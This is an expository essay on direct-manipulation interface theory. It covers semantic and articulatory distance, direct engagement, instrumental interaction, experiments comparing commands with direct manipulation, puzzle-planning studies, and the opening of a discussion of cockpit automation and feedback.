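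The usual solution is a higher-level language, which has single expressions for things people often want to do. If a text editor has a command for deleting a word, the user doesn't have to do any of the planning described above. Consistency also helps. If the same pattern works for deleting a word, a line and a paragraph, the user has to work it out only once.

A tool that closely matches one intention is less useful for others. An editor that could delete only whole words and whole paragraphs couldn't remove the last three letters of a word. Norman's example was an apple-peeler, which suits its job very well but is useful for almost nothing else. He thought the level of a tool should match the level of the user's intention, but admitted that this was easier to say than to do. He also thought people would always need some low-level tools, if only to make and modify the high-level ones.

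Designers can try to make a language both general and specialized by letting users add to it. Hutchins and colleagues gave Lisp and Unix as examples. Lisp, a programming language popular in artificial intelligence research, has a small, simple core, and over the years programmers had built layers of specialized functions on top of it. Unix began with a set of general operations, and its makers encouraged users to combine them into their own commands. In both cases, users could bring the language closer to how they thought about a job.

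Both systems became enormous as a result. Their manuals grew, maintenance got harder, and even the experts didn't know everything the systems contained. Users were spared one kind of work but took on another, because they now had to find the right expression among thousands and learn more about the language and less about the task. The growth continued after 1985. The Unix command for listing files had 11 options in 1979, and its descendant on a 2017 Linux system had 58.

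Displays involve the same trade-off. A rate dial answers one question very well, but if a screen has a dial for every quantity anyone might want, the user has to search for the right one. Hutchins and colleagues considered giving up generality and building a separate system for each kind of work. The spreadsheet shows how well this can work, although a system built for one kind of work makes many other tasks awkward or impossible. Plain English has words for both bits and paragraphs, but using it doesn't avoid the choice, because something still has to turn the words into operations.

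Changing the form of an interface is often easier than changing what it can express. A designer can rename a command or redraw an icon in an afternoon. This shortens the articulatory distance, but it doesn't help a user whose idea has no counterpart in the software. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) uses the two gulfs to make this argument about software design in general. If the user and the software have no common meaning, the gulf may be unbridgeable, however the interface is adjusted. For example, if a program has no time limits on sharing, someone who wants to share a photograph with their family for one week can't do so, however clear the buttons are, and can only set a reminder to take it down.

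### What practice does

Hutchins and colleagues quoted an expert vi user who objected to calling such an editor indirect, asking "How could anything be more direct?" When he wanted to delete a word, he said, he just thought "delete that word", his fingers typed "dw", and the word disappeared.

They accepted that this feeling was real and as strong as any that a well-designed interface could produce. But they titled the section on it "Automated Behavior Does Not Reduce Semantic Distance". "Automated behavior" here means the habits of a practised user, not machines taking over work, as a present-day reader might assume. Practice makes the user's steps quicker and less conscious but leaves the user to do all of them, whereas a machine that did part of the job would relieve the user of some.

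A beginner has to work out which command will carry out an intention. With enough practice, the user remembers the command instead of having to plan. This makes the interface easier for that user, but the system does no more than before to bridge the gap between intention and command, so the next beginner will have just as much to work out. A designer who asks only experts would therefore get the wrong idea of what to build.

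The vi example doesn't fit the argument very well. The user wants to delete a word, and "dw" means "delete a word", so the semantic distance was already short. The expert had mostly learned the form of the command. The letter writer is a better example. Someone who has formatted hundreds of letters may replace ".pp" with ".sp" without thinking, and feel that they are simply changing the paragraphs. But when they want numbered paragraphs for the first time, they again have to work out which codes will produce them.

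Psychologists have tested a much simpler version of the claim about practice. People respond faster to a signal on the left when they press a left-hand key than when they press a right-hand one. Dutta and Proctor (1992), in *Persistence of stimulus-response compatibility effects with extended practice*, asked whether enough practice would remove the difference. According to Rottermann and Vu (2009), in *Reversing the Simon Effect with Prior Practice of Noncorresponding Location Words*, people in that study did 300 trials a day for eight days. Reaction times fell by roughly 30 milliseconds in the first four days with every arrangement of signals and keys, but people remained faster when signal and key matched. Dutta and Proctor concluded that the fastest time people can reach with practice is probably shorter when the two match.

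This is what we would expect if practice makes the gulf easier to cross without narrowing it. But the evidence is about articulatory distance, and the 1985 paper's claim was about semantic distance. That claim is also partly true by definition, because Hutchins and colleagues measured distance by how much the user has to supply, not by how long it takes. An experiment can show whether the definition identifies something that still matters to experts, though it can't prove the definition right. For left and right keys it does still matter, at least after 2,400 trials, which is much less practice than a vi user gets in ten years.

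Practice can reverse such habits. When people respond to the colour of a signal, they are usually faster if it appears on the same side as the correct key, even though its position is irrelevant. Rottermann and Vu had 80 students practise pressing a left or right key according to the colour of the words "left" and "right". For half of them, the correct key was always the opposite of the word. After 84 trials, the students responded to coloured circles on the left or right of the screen. Those who had practised only with opposite words took 524 milliseconds when the circle was on the opposite side from the key and 553 when it was on the same side, the reverse of the usual pattern. The other students, who had practised with an even mixture of matching and opposite words, showed the usual pattern.

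A few minutes of practice had therefore overturned a preference that people normally bring to a task. This doesn't contradict Dutta and Proctor, since it concerns what carries over into a new task, not how fast people can become with an awkward arrangement. But it is a reason to be cautious about calling any arrangement natural.

Users can shorten the semantic distance themselves by starting to think about the task in the system's terms. An accountant who has used spreadsheets for years may see a new problem as rows and columns, and then has little to translate. Norman similarly thought that the language of the machine came to influence users' intentions.

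Hutchins and colleagues warned that users who adopt a specialized language's way of thinking may never form the intentions that the language makes hard to carry out. They concluded that an interface should offer a good, consistent way of thinking about the subject, since users can't adopt one that changes from screen to screen. They did not explain how to distinguish learning a new way of thinking from mere habit. An expert who says that the intention comes to mind and the fingers do the rest might be describing either.

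### The piano and the violin

Hutchins and colleagues wrote that a piano is semantically more direct than a violin for a beginner who wants to play middle C. On the piano, the beginner finds the right key and presses it. On the violin, the beginner has to put the bow on the G string, press a finger on the string in precisely the right place and draw the bow. The piano has one key for each note, while the violin has an unlimited number of finger positions, many of which produce no proper note.

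For playing a piece of music well, though, the violin is the more direct instrument, because the player has more control over the sound. A violinist can add vibrato, a slight wavering of pitch, by rocking the finger on the string, whereas a pianist can't bend a note once the key has thrown the hammer at the strings. Which instrument is better therefore depends on which of the two questions about semantic distance is being asked. A player can express simple things more concisely on the piano, but can express things on the violin that the piano doesn't allow.

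The example also complicates the account of practice, because players' goals change as they improve. They stop trying to produce notes and start trying to shape them, which changes the distance between their intentions and the instrument even though the instrument stays the same. An interface can suit a beginner very well and get in the way a year later, or frustrate a beginner and suit the same person later. Hutchins and colleagues added that virtuosos sometimes think of the task more broadly than the interface allows for, and "misuse" its limited tools to do things the designer never thought of.

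For this reason, Hollan and colleagues called it an "egregious error" to discuss an interface's design apart from the task it supports. Steamer gave students several views of the same engine. Some imitated a real ship's gauges, and others were diagrams like those experts seemed to have in mind when they reasoned about it. A student learning to read a ship's control panel needs the gauges, but one trying to understand why the oil pressure has dropped will probably find a diagram of the pipes more useful.

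## Why can an interface feel like handling the thing itself, and when does that fail?

A student using Steamer could close a valve by clicking on its picture. If the program had taken typed commands instead, the student might have typed "close feed valve" and read "feed valve closed" in reply. The semantic and articulatory distances would both be short for anyone who knows English, but the student would still be telling an intermediary to close the valve.

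Hutchins and colleagues thought that distance explained why a system was hard to use but didn't capture the essence of direct manipulation. They called the missing part direct engagement, the feeling of acting on the objects themselves and not through an intermediary. Someone analysing data should feel that they are handling the data, and someone playing a game that they are touching things in the game's world. This feeling must come from the way the picture behaves, since Steamer's engine was a simulation and had no real valve to touch.

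### A conversation or a world

The 1985 paper contrasts two metaphors for using a computer. In the conversation metaphor, the user and the system exchange descriptions of a world that the user usually can't see. Someone who types "rm draft" to delete a file describes the action, and the system carries it out. In the model-world metaphor, the interface is itself a world in which the user acts. Someone who drags the file's icon into a bin performs the action and watches it happen.

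Two years later, Hutchins (1987) described the drawbacks of a hidden world in *Metaphors for Interface Design*. Users have to keep track of things they can't see, so they may give a sensible command in the wrong place, or keep asking for lists of files before they do anything to one. But language lets them refer to a great many things with a short phrase, and the intermediary works out which ones they mean.

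An interface can show objects on the screen and still be a conversation rather than a model world. Hutchins gave the examples of SHRDLU, described in 1972, which followed English instructions about a set of toy blocks, and "Put That There", from 1980, which combined speech with pointing. Users of both could see the objects the whole time, but they still described what they wanted and the program did it. Pointing was part of the description because it specified which object the user meant.

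Whether there seems to be an intermediary also depends on how the user thinks of the command. Hutchins noticed that some experienced vi users no longer thought of "dw" as an order to the editor but as a spell that made the word vanish. He compared this to saying "I resign", which brings about what it describes. But the impression ends when a typing mistake gets the reply "Command not found", because a reply shows that the user was addressing an intermediary.

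### What the feeling requires

Hutchins and colleagues admitted that they knew little about what produces direct engagement, but they gave four minimum requirements:

1. The semantic and articulatory distances are short in both gulfs.
2. Input and output are inter-referential, which means that the user can take something the system has shown and use it as part of the next command.
3. The system responds without delay, except where a delay belongs to the subject itself.
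4. The interface is unobtrusive. A user who notices it is no longer dealing only with the objects.

Their example of the second requirement was a list of files. A user might ask for the list and get three names: budget, draft and notes. On most systems of the time, these were just words on the screen. To delete the draft, the user had to give its name in a new command. Erasing the word "draft" from the screen would not have affected the file, and deleting the file would have left the word there until the user asked for a new list.

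Now suppose the user can point at "draft" in the list and press a delete key, and both the file and its entry disappear. The user has made part of the system's output into part of a command, and the command has changed that output. Hutchins and colleagues wanted interfaces to allow both. If the user instead copied "draft" from the old kind of list and pasted it into a typed command, the output would become part of a command but would not change, because the word on the screen would still be only a name.

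The entries don't have to be pictures, as long as they behave like the files. Screen editors already met this condition for text, since people edited the same letters that had appeared as they typed. The term "inter-referential" came from Stephen Draper, Norman's co-editor, but the idea was slightly older. In *Presentation Based User Interfaces*, Ciccarelli (1981) had proposed that user and system communicate by manipulating shared "presentations", which could be text or pictures.

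The third requirement has an exception for processes that are slow in reality, so a simulated boiler should take time to heat up. Otherwise, a quick response lets people correct an action while performing it and judge the result by watching, which leaves them less to remember. For the fourth requirement, Hutchins and colleagues compared the user to someone at a well-staged play who willingly forgets that the people on stage are actors.

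These requirements are easier to meet in some programs than in others. Johnson and Roberts pointed out that the images in a drawing program are the things the user wants to change, whereas the images in a file manager or a database only represent information. They concluded that programs of the second kind have one level of indirection that no design can remove.

### From a list to an explanation

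Hutchins and colleagues had complained that Shneiderman's checklist did not explain anything. In 1987 Hutchins conceded that their own account of engagement had also ended in a checklist, and he tried to explain why it worked. In a conversation, a description is separate from the thing it refers to, so something has to interpret the description before anything can happen. A user who drags an icon across the screen experiences the movement as moving the icon, not as describing a move, so no intermediary is needed to interpret it.

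This works only if the user can't ask for something impossible, because the system would have to reject the request. In the physical world, nobody can pick up an object that isn't there, and Hutchins wanted interfaces to rule out impossible actions in the same way. He imagined a program for typing English that required a "u" after every "q". It could treat any other letter as an error, or it could provide a single key that types "qu", which would make the mistake impossible. This also gives a reason for Shneiderman's claim that direct manipulation rarely needs error messages.

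The explanation is better than the list, but it overstates how much a model world reduces articulatory distance. In 1985 the aim was to shorten that distance. In 1987 Hutchins argued that a model world eliminates it, since the action and its expression are the same thing. Johnson and Roberts ranked four ways of moving a circle by how direct they were: pulling it with a finger on the screen, using a mouse, pressing arrow keys and typing a command. They noted that some people had difficulty with the mouse because it moves on the desk while the pointer moves on the screen. For those people, some articulatory distance remained even though the circle was part of a model world. Semantic distance remains too, as Hutchins acknowledged.

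### A space of interfaces

Hutchins and colleagues placed four kinds of interface along two dimensions, distance and engagement. The table gives examples of each kind.

| | Interface as conversation | Interface as model world |
|---|---|---|
| Long distance | Low-level language: replacing formatting codes to change the look of paragraphs | Low-level world: drawing a bar chart one rectangle at a time |
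| Short distance | High-level language: typing one command that produces block paragraphs | Direct manipulation: pulling a circle to where it should go |

A low-level language is usually the least direct interface, because the user has to work through an intermediary and can't describe the task to it in their own terms. A high-level language still has an intermediary but can be very efficient. Hutchins and colleagues thought it might be better than direct manipulation for some tasks.

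The low-level world helps explain why systems that people love at first can become tedious. Someone making a bar chart in a drawing program can take hold of every bar, which is pleasant to begin with. But they also have to work out each bar's height, set it by hand, and do it all again when the figures change. Hutchins and colleagues said that some then-recent products gave an immediate sense of engagement, but that with experience users found them clumsy and had to make too many decisions at the wrong level. The same drawing program is direct for someone who only wants to move a circle.

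The two dimensions are linked because short distances are the first requirement for direct engagement. A low-level world should therefore not be able to produce it. Hutchins and colleagues responded that such interfaces engage people with the world on the screen but not properly with the world of their task. The person drawing the chart is engaged with rectangles but cares about sales figures.

### When acting directly is the wrong way to work

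Hutchins and colleagues also listed what direct manipulation does badly. Many of these weaknesses arise because users can't refer to things by describing them. Hutchins later gave the example of a writer who wants to change every word beginning with s in a paper. A writer with an assistant who understands descriptions can ask for this in one sentence, without knowing how many such words there are or where they appear. In a model world, the writer may have to find and change each word by hand.

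Direct manipulation also has trouble with variables and with sets of objects. A picture of a file stands for that file, and it is hard to draw one that stands for any file or for every file older than a month. The 1985 paper opens with a partial solution, an imaginary statistics program that lets the user circle a cluster of points on a graph and analyse them separately. Circling works well for points the user can see, but it can't express a rule for choosing points from next month's data. Hutchins and colleagues knew of no really useful way to program a computer by direct manipulation, and expected conventional programming languages to survive.

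Precision is a problem because dragging is only as precise as the user's hand. Someone who needs a margin of exactly 24 millimetres may do better to type the number than to drag the edge of the page. Screen space is another problem. Hutchins pointed out that even a moderately complicated world soon has more objects than fit on a screen, so the user needs extra controls just to find them.

Direct manipulation doesn't help people who don't understand their task. Even if the interface is invisible, the user still faces all the difficulty of the task itself, as Norman and his son found with their pinball games. Direct manipulation also doesn't necessarily help people who understand the task very well. Hutchins and colleagues worried that interfaces built around familiar ways of thinking would miss the most exciting use of computers, which was to provide new ways of thinking.

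They wrote that a repetitive operation is probably best done with a script, a written set of instructions for the computer to carry out. The theory therefore already has a place for delegation. A writer who uses a script to change every word beginning with s no longer makes the changes and may not see them happen, so the writer has to check the result afterwards. This delegation is limited, because a script follows the steps its author put into it, whereas an agent chooses its own.

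Hutchins wondered whether direct manipulation could include scripts. Users might build a script by assembling pieces on the screen, and they would then be acting directly on the description. But he asked whether the script, once running, would be a new intermediary that they had created. He said he had no easy answers.

He was more hopeful about combining the two metaphors. He had been studying teams of four to six people who track a ship's position as it enters or leaves San Diego harbour. They talk to each other and work on the same chart, and one of them may set up a plotting tool for another to use. He suggested that a user and a software agent could similarly share a world that both can act in and discuss, which he called collaborative manipulation.

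Two additions to Steamer worked roughly like this. One, called Designer, showed people where their diagrams broke principles of graphic design and could demonstrate corrections on the diagram itself. The other chose which instruments to show an operator monitoring a process. If the operator rejected an instrument as irrelevant, the program learned from that. It was partly meant to draw attention to evidence against the operator's current theory, but Hutchins admitted in a footnote that rejecting instruments could let an operator persist with a faulty theory.

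### Tools between the hand and the object

Direct manipulation became the usual way of working with a computer, yet many tasks on such computers are not very direct. To enlarge text in a typical drawing program, a user clicks on the text, finds a command in a menu, types a number into a dialog box and clicks OK, so only the first click is on the text itself. Using a mouse for every step would not make the task direct, as Johnson and Roberts had noticed when they compared stretching a window by its corner with choosing "Resize" from a menu.

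In *Instrumental Interaction*, Beaudouin-Lafon (2000) argued that such a sequence is no different in principle from typing a command, with the menu item as its name, the number as its argument and the OK button as the return key. He based his alternative on how people use physical tools, since they rarely paint with their fingers or open doors without handles. He described interfaces in terms of domain objects, which the user works on, and instruments, which come between the user and those objects. A scroll bar, for example, is an instrument that turns the user's dragging into a command that moves the document.

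In *Instrumental Interaction*, a 2025 handbook chapter with the same title as the earlier paper, Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay objected that neither Shneiderman nor Hutchins and colleagues had defined the "object of interest". The chapter defines it as the conceptual object that a person manipulates to achieve a goal, provided that the system shows it visually and it is relevant to the current activity.

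They were right that the earlier papers did not formally define the object of interest, but Hutchins and colleagues came close when they described the objects as those "of our goals and intentions". The chapter's more useful addition is that the object of interest changes during the work. A writer may turn from a report to one of its paragraphs, or to a style (a named set of formatting choices, such as font and margins). Even a tool can become the object of interest. When a pencil breaks, the writer's attention moves from the text to the pencil, and the sharpener becomes the tool.

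Beaudouin-Lafon proposed three measures for comparing instruments:

- **Indirection** has two parts: the distance on the screen between the instrument and the object, and the time between the user's action and the object's response. A handle on the corner of a shape scores low on both. A dialog box scores high, because it may be far from the object and does nothing until the user clicks OK.
- **Integration** is the number of independent movements the instrument uses, divided by the number the input device can detect. A mouse moves in two dimensions and a scroll bar uses one, so the scroll bar scores 1/2. A control that lets the user drag the page in any direction scores 2/2, or 1. Turning an object about three axes with a mouse scores 3/2.
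- **Compatibility** is how closely the user's action resembles the object's response. Dragging an object scores high. A scroll bar scores low because pulling it down moves the document up, and typing a number to change the size of a letter scores lower still.

A tool that scores worse on directness can still be the better choice. A light switch by the door is convenient because it is far from the bulb. Typing a number has low compatibility but gives an exact result.

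Compatibility is close to articulatory distance on the input side in the 1985 theory, and the time part of indirection is close to that theory's requirement for a quick response. Integration is new, and it is a number, whereas the 1985 theory has no numerical measures. None of the three measures covers semantic distance, so a tool for replacing ".pp" with ".sp" could do well on all of them without making the job any clearer to Norman's letter writer.

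Beaudouin-Lafon said that his model extends and generalizes direct manipulation, which fairly describes its relation to the 1985 theory too. Its use of tools is consistent with the claim by Hutchins and colleagues that a model world has no intermediary between the user and the objects. They meant an intermediary that interprets descriptions, as a listener does, and a tool such as a pencil doesn't interpret anything. Their own statistics program also had many tools. To plot data, the user fetched a graph icon and drew lines to it from the columns of figures.

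Instrumental interaction corrects the idea that an interface must go unnoticed. Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay agreed that a familiar tool can feel like part of the hand. But they also wanted people to look at their tools, adjust them and make specialized versions, which they can't do if the tools are invisible.

The approach also fixes some of the failures that Hutchins and colleagues listed. Beaudouin-Lafon built a find-and-replace tool that highlights every match in yellow as the user types. Clicking a match replaces it and turns it red, and clicking again restores it. Marks in the scroll bar show where the other matches are. This nearly solves the problem of the words beginning with s, because the program finds them from a description, while the user sees them all and decides about each one. He used a version of the tool to index a book, entering a list of words and then picking which occurrences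 to include.

Sets of objects can be treated similarly. In an example from *Interaction Substrates* (Mackay and Beaudouin-Lafon, 2025), a user gives two logos the same style, and changing the style's colour then changes both logos. The user still acts on a single visible object, but that object now represents a rule. The paper also recommends that a program keep objects aligned once the user has lined them up, so that the user doesn't have to repeat the command whenever one moves.

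Each of these solutions works only if a designer has thought of the right tool in advance. Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay acknowledged that users of instruments have no general language for making new ones, whereas Unix users can write scripts. They also wrote that the model doesn't suit interfaces in which people type requests in words, from the command line to ChatGPT.

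## Do people work better when the gulfs are smaller?

Shneiderman claimed that users of direct manipulation would learn quickly, work fast and make few mistakes. Others could test these claims. If these systems are good because their gulfs are narrow, people should do better moving icons than typing commands.

### Commands, menus and icons

The first results were discouraging. In *User performance with command, menu, and iconic interfaces* (1985), Whiteside, Jones, Levy and Wixon tested 76 people with varying computer experience on seven interfaces that used commands, menus or icons. They reported large differences between the systems, but how well people did and which system they preferred were related to the care taken in the design, not to the interface style. Users had trouble with feedback, help and finding their way around in all three styles. Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez, in *Evaluating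 Two Aspects of Direct Manipulation in Advanced Cockpits* (1992), summarized the study as finding that the iconic interfaces were worse than the other two styles for new users and for people transferring from another system.

The study compared only seven interfaces across three styles, so at least one style had no more than two examples, and a single badly designed product could have made that whole style look poor. Iconic products were also very new in 1985. The results still count against the idea that putting pictures on a screen is enough to narrow the gulfs.

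Wixon later argued, with Good, that the categories themselves were part of the problem (*Interface Style and Eclecticism*, 1987). They described people who knew a menu system so well that they typed their choices before the menus appeared, using the menus as a command language. The Macintosh hid many of its commands until the user pulled down a menu. Wixon and Good complained that you can't tell from a label such as "direct manipulation" how much direct manipulation a system has. Semantic and articulatory distance are matters of degree, but neither had a unit, so nobody could have used them to rank the seven interfaces.

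Novices did better with direct manipulation on an Apple Macintosh than with typed commands on an IBM PC running MS-DOS. In *A Study of File Manipulation by Novices Using Commands vs. Direct Manipulation*, Margono and Shneiderman had thirty people use both machines. None had used either before, and most had never used a computer. They practised twice on each with an instruction sheet, then had to create, copy, rename and erase a file without it.

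| Average result | IBM PC | Macintosh |
|---|---|---|
| First practice | 9.37 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Second practice | 5.1 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| Test | 5.77 minutes | 4.80 minutes |
| Errors in the test | 2.03 | 0.80 |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 3.80 | 5.37 |
| People who preferred it | 10 | 18 |

On the Macintosh, people made about 60 per cent fewer errors but took only 17 per cent less time. The difference in time would not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the differences in errors and satisfaction easily do. An experimenter sat beside each person and helped when they got stuck, which may have shortened the slowest attempts on both machines.

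The Macintosh's advantage was smaller because people had to learn to use the mouse, despite its short articulatory distance. Almost everyone struggled with it for the first few minutes, and five people had great difficulty with it throughout.

Some of the Macintosh tasks weren't very direct either. To copy a file, the user clicked on its icon and then chose "Duplicate" from a menu. The main difference came afterwards. On the Macintosh, a second icon appeared beside the first, while the PC displayed "1 file(s) copied" and users had to request a list to see the new file. Because the computers differed in how users gave commands, how results were shown, and in their screens and keyboards, the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

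Karat (1987), in *Evaluating User Interface Complexity*, also found a large advantage for direct manipulation over a command language. Ballas and colleagues report that people who pointed at icons and dragged them were consistently faster on several file tasks, but that the command language was faster for one type of task. The 1985 theory leads us to expect exceptions like this. Ballas and colleagues gave the example of deleting every file whose name ends in "text", which the Macintosh had no single expression for.

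Karat had also tried to predict the results using a method Kieras and Polson developed, which describes what a user has to know to operate a system. The predictions failed, and he blamed the models for paying too little attention to errors. That explanation fits the results for the thirty beginners, whose errors differed much more between the machines than their times did. A model that assumes users make no errors will miss a benefit that is largely a reduction in errors.

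### Less thinking, but no less time

Measuring total time can also miss a change in the kind of work people do. In a laboratory experiment designed to test Norman's model, some people used a direct manipulation interface and others a menu-based one. The researchers also varied the instructions and how familiar the task was. They drew on a psychological theory about how people identify their own actions. For example, someone using a light switch may think of the action as pressing a switch or as getting more light.

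The two groups took about the same total time, but the people using direct manipulation spent more of it on physical movements and less on everything else, which presumably included most of the thinking. This is some of the best evidence for Hutchins and colleagues' claim that direct interfaces take less mental effort, but it also shows that people who need less effort don't necessarily finish sooner. The results depended on the combination of interface, instructions and familiarity, and the researchers concluded that Norman's model may not hold under all conditions.

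Elkerton and Palmiter, cited by Ballas and colleagues, had suggested a principle that would explain the exchange. They thought direct manipulation works by replacing complicated thinking with looking and moving. If so, it should help most when a picture can replace a lot of the thinking in a task, and little when the thinking is already easy or no picture would make it easier.

In his 1991 thesis, *The effects of using icons and direct manipulation interfaces*, Lee tested separately two features that usually come together. He built four versions of an interface for a simple office task, with icons, direct manipulation, both or neither, and gave each version to twelve people. Those with direct manipulation finished sooner and performed more actions per second. Lee found too little evidence to say that icons helped. Designers could therefore offer direct manipulation without pictures, as VisiCalc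 did, and adding pictures alone might not help.

Most of these experiments measured speed and errors on small tasks. Benson and her colleagues instead measured results that would matter to an employer, including costs, stock levels and late deliveries. According to Ballas and colleagues, they compared two interfaces to a system for manufacturing parts. One used menus, function keys and typed commands, and the other used direct manipulation, with a mouse and a continuous display of the important information. The direct manipulation interface was better on three of five measures.

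None of this shows whether semantic distance, articulatory distance or direct engagement produced the benefit. Ballas and colleagues wrote in 1992 that no earlier research had tried to separate distance from engagement, and they separated the two in a simulated cockpit.

Terwilliger and Polson (1997), in *Relationships Between Users' and Interfaces' Task Representations*, came closer to testing semantic distance itself by studying people making graphs. A person told to plot sales by month might immediately convert the instruction into "months along the bottom, sales up the side", or might keep thinking of it in the original words. In an earlier experiment, Terwilliger and Polson had found that some people seemed to convert their instructions before touching the computer, and then had considerable trouble with an interface that didn't need the conversion. In the 1997 experiment, people who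 had not already converted their instructions had trouble at first with an interface that required it, but learned it fairly quickly.

These results support the claim that distance depends on the person as well as the interface. They also suggest that a semantic distance can be large at first but short-lived, at least when the conversion is easy to learn.

### When moves are cheap

In 1991, Svendsen found an exception to these researchers' shared assumption that less effort is better. *Interface Design*, a 1995 conference paper by Gilmore, describes the experiment. Svendsen had people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which they move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They were asked to keep trying until they had found the shortest solution twice in a row. Those who typed commands did this sooner and made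 fewer errors than those who moved the disks directly.

Kenton O'Hara and Stephen Payne, psychologists at Cardiff, got the same result with the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame with one empty space until they are in order. When each move took several keystrokes instead of one, people planned more and stopped reacting to whatever was on the screen. Gilmore reports that they also compared a fast system with an otherwise identical slow one. People who had used the slow system solved the puzzle in fewer moves, even in the last five attempts, when everyone used the same system.

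Gilmore combined both changes in one experiment. Some people clicked on the tiles themselves, while others clicked on buttons beside the puzzle, one for each tile. The computer responded after either half a second or two and a half seconds. Both groups used clicks to express the same moves, so the buttons hardly changed the semantic distance, but they took away the feeling of handling the tiles. The delay broke another requirement for direct engagement, that the system respond at once.

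With direct clicking, people needed an average of 93 moves to solve each puzzle when the response was quick and 35 when it was slow. The delay also reduced the number of moves for people using the buttons, but by less.

O'Hara and Payne's explanation is that people weigh the time and effort of acting against the time and effort of thinking. Gilmore's figures show how this could work. If the full delay followed every move, a person who made 35 moves instead of 93 avoided 58 delays, which add up to 145 seconds on the slow system and 29 on the fast one. If finding the shorter solution takes a minute of thought, planning saves 85 seconds overall on the slow system but wastes 31 on the fast one. Trying things was the quicker way to finish on the fast system, so people who clicked around were not necessarily being careless.

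A delay might lead people to plan more just by giving them time to think, whether they want it or not. But one of the three experiments in *Planning and the user interface* (O'Hara and Payne, 1999) made it harder only to undo a move, which gave people no extra time before a forward move. Summarizing this work, *The role of interface style in planning* (van Nimwegen and colleagues, 2005) reports that the harder it was for people to recover from errors, the more they planned. Easy undoing, which Shneiderman valued for making people less anxious, also gives them less reason to think ahead.

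### Did people learn more?

Making fewer moves is not always better. People who made 93 quick moves would have spent about 47 seconds waiting for the computer, compared with 88 seconds for those who made 35 slow ones. There is little reason to save moves when each one takes little time or effort and does no harm.

Gilmore also tested what people could do afterwards, which is a better test. Everyone in his experiment went on to two new puzzles, all using the same interface, which had a delay of just under a second. One was a larger version of the 8-puzzle. The other looked quite different, with tiles that slid along tracks and had little room to pass each other. On this second puzzle, people who had practised with a slow response needed the fewest moves. Those who had practised with the fast, direct interface made the quickest individual moves, but both groups who had used the buttons solved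 the puzzle sooner. Combining several measures, Gilmore estimated a 40 per cent difference between the supposedly best and worst interfaces, in favour of the worst. His paper only summarises the experiment and doesn't give the number of participants.

Help from the interface can also leave people knowing less about what they are doing. Van Nimwegen and colleagues (2004), in *Over Assisting Interface*, gave people a series of puzzles and, in half the conditions, greyed out any move that was not allowed. This is close to Hutchins's proposal to rule out impossible actions instead of reporting them as errors. Everyone learned to solve the puzzles, and greying out moves made little difference to how well they did. But people who had the help were worse at stating the rule behind the puzzle. Months later, those who had worked without the help recognized the task faster and did better on a similar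 one.

The effect also occurs with the gulf of evaluation. In *The influence of goal-state access cost on planning during problem solving*, Waldron, Patrick and Duggan (2011) asked 36 people to rearrange blocks to match a target pattern. Some had to move the mouse and wait 2.5 seconds to see the target. This made the last stage of evaluation, comparing the current state with the goal, harder. These people relied more on memory and did more of their planning before acting. In *Paying the price works*, Morgan and Patrick (2013) found that hiding the target in a similar way helped people solve a four-disk Tower of Hanoi and recover from interruptions.

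The extra effort or delay has to be fairly small to help, though. Seven, Boehm and Watson (1971), in *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer*, had twenty people solve a planning problem on an early interactive system, and locked twelve of them out temporarily after each set of results. Those who waited five minutes did better work in less time than people with free access. An eight-minute wait was disruptive, especially for experienced users. The groups were tiny, so the exact times mean little, but later research on much shorter waits found a similar limit. Gould, Cox and colleagues (2016), in *Now Check Your Input*, found that a brief lockout encouraged people to check what they had entered, while a longer one encouraged them to do something else.

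Direct manipulation doesn't always make puzzles harder. *Thinking With a Mouse* used a three-disk Tower of Hanoi and a disguised version of it, in which monsters change the sizes of the globes they hold. The two puzzles have the same structure, but people find the monster version much harder. People who could manipulate the globes on a screen solved that version in half the time of those using paper and pencil. One likely reason is that the disguised version is hard to keep in mind, and the screen kept track of it for them. This result doesn't contradict O'Hara and Payne, because the comparison was with paper, not with a slower computer. But it does show that a good display can save people effort that was only hindering them.

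### Is this a problem for the theory?

Hutchins and colleagues could reply that they set out to explain the feeling of directness and the effort of using an interface, not how well people solve puzzles. They warned against equating directness with ease of use. The 8-puzzle is difficult whatever the interface. Gilmore's results don't suggest that clicking a button feels more direct than clicking a tile, or that a delay makes a move easier.

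This is a good defence of the explanation, but it leaves the theory less useful as advice. Norman wanted designers to bridge the gulfs for people, and his reasons apply to each crossing separately. A narrower gulf takes less thought to cross each time, but the puzzle experiments show that narrowing it can also change how often people cross and how much they think between crossings.

Kirsh's Tetris players, by contrast, benefited from easy actions because they learned something useful from each one. A player who turns a piece sees immediately whether it fits. Someone who slides one tile in an 8-puzzle learns almost nothing about whether the next twenty moves will work, and so can keep trying for a long time without making much progress in understanding the puzzle. Most file tasks are more like Tetris in this respect. Someone who drags a document into the wrong folder sees the mistake and drags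 it out again, and there is no deeper strategy to discover.

The advice looks most doubtful for systems meant to teach, such as Steamer. Gilmore came closest to testing this by making two versions of a computer tutorial on two-stroke engines, one with commands and one with direct manipulation. Almost everyone learned something, and the choice of interface made no difference.

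## What did cockpit automation show about watching a machine work?

In the experiments described so far, people did the whole task themselves. Norman had already warned in 1986 that a powerful, intelligent system can turn its user into "a passive observer of operations" who no longer controls what happens or how. He called this problem "overautomation" and said it kept coming up in factories, offices and aircraft cockpits.

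If a system has too little power, people have to do so much work to get from their intentions to its controls that they feel out of control again, so he didn't conclude that designers should simply automate less. He traced the difficulty to people wanting machines that make up for their inadequacies while also wanting to feel in charge of the outcome.

Aviation was a good place to study how people watch a machine work, because pilots regularly handed the flying to autopilots and investigators documented what went wrong in unusual detail.

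### Trouble that the autopilot hid

In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot countered the resulting pull to the right until it could correct no further. The crew then had too little time to work out what was wrong. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control, and it was severely damaged.

Norman's *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) used this case and two others to argue that the problem was poor feedback, not automation itself. In one, a second officer noticed fuel dropping in a tank that wasn't supposed to be feeding the engines. The captain sent him back to look at the wing through a cabin window, then noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the autopilot had been quietly compensating for an imbalance of about 2,000 pounds.

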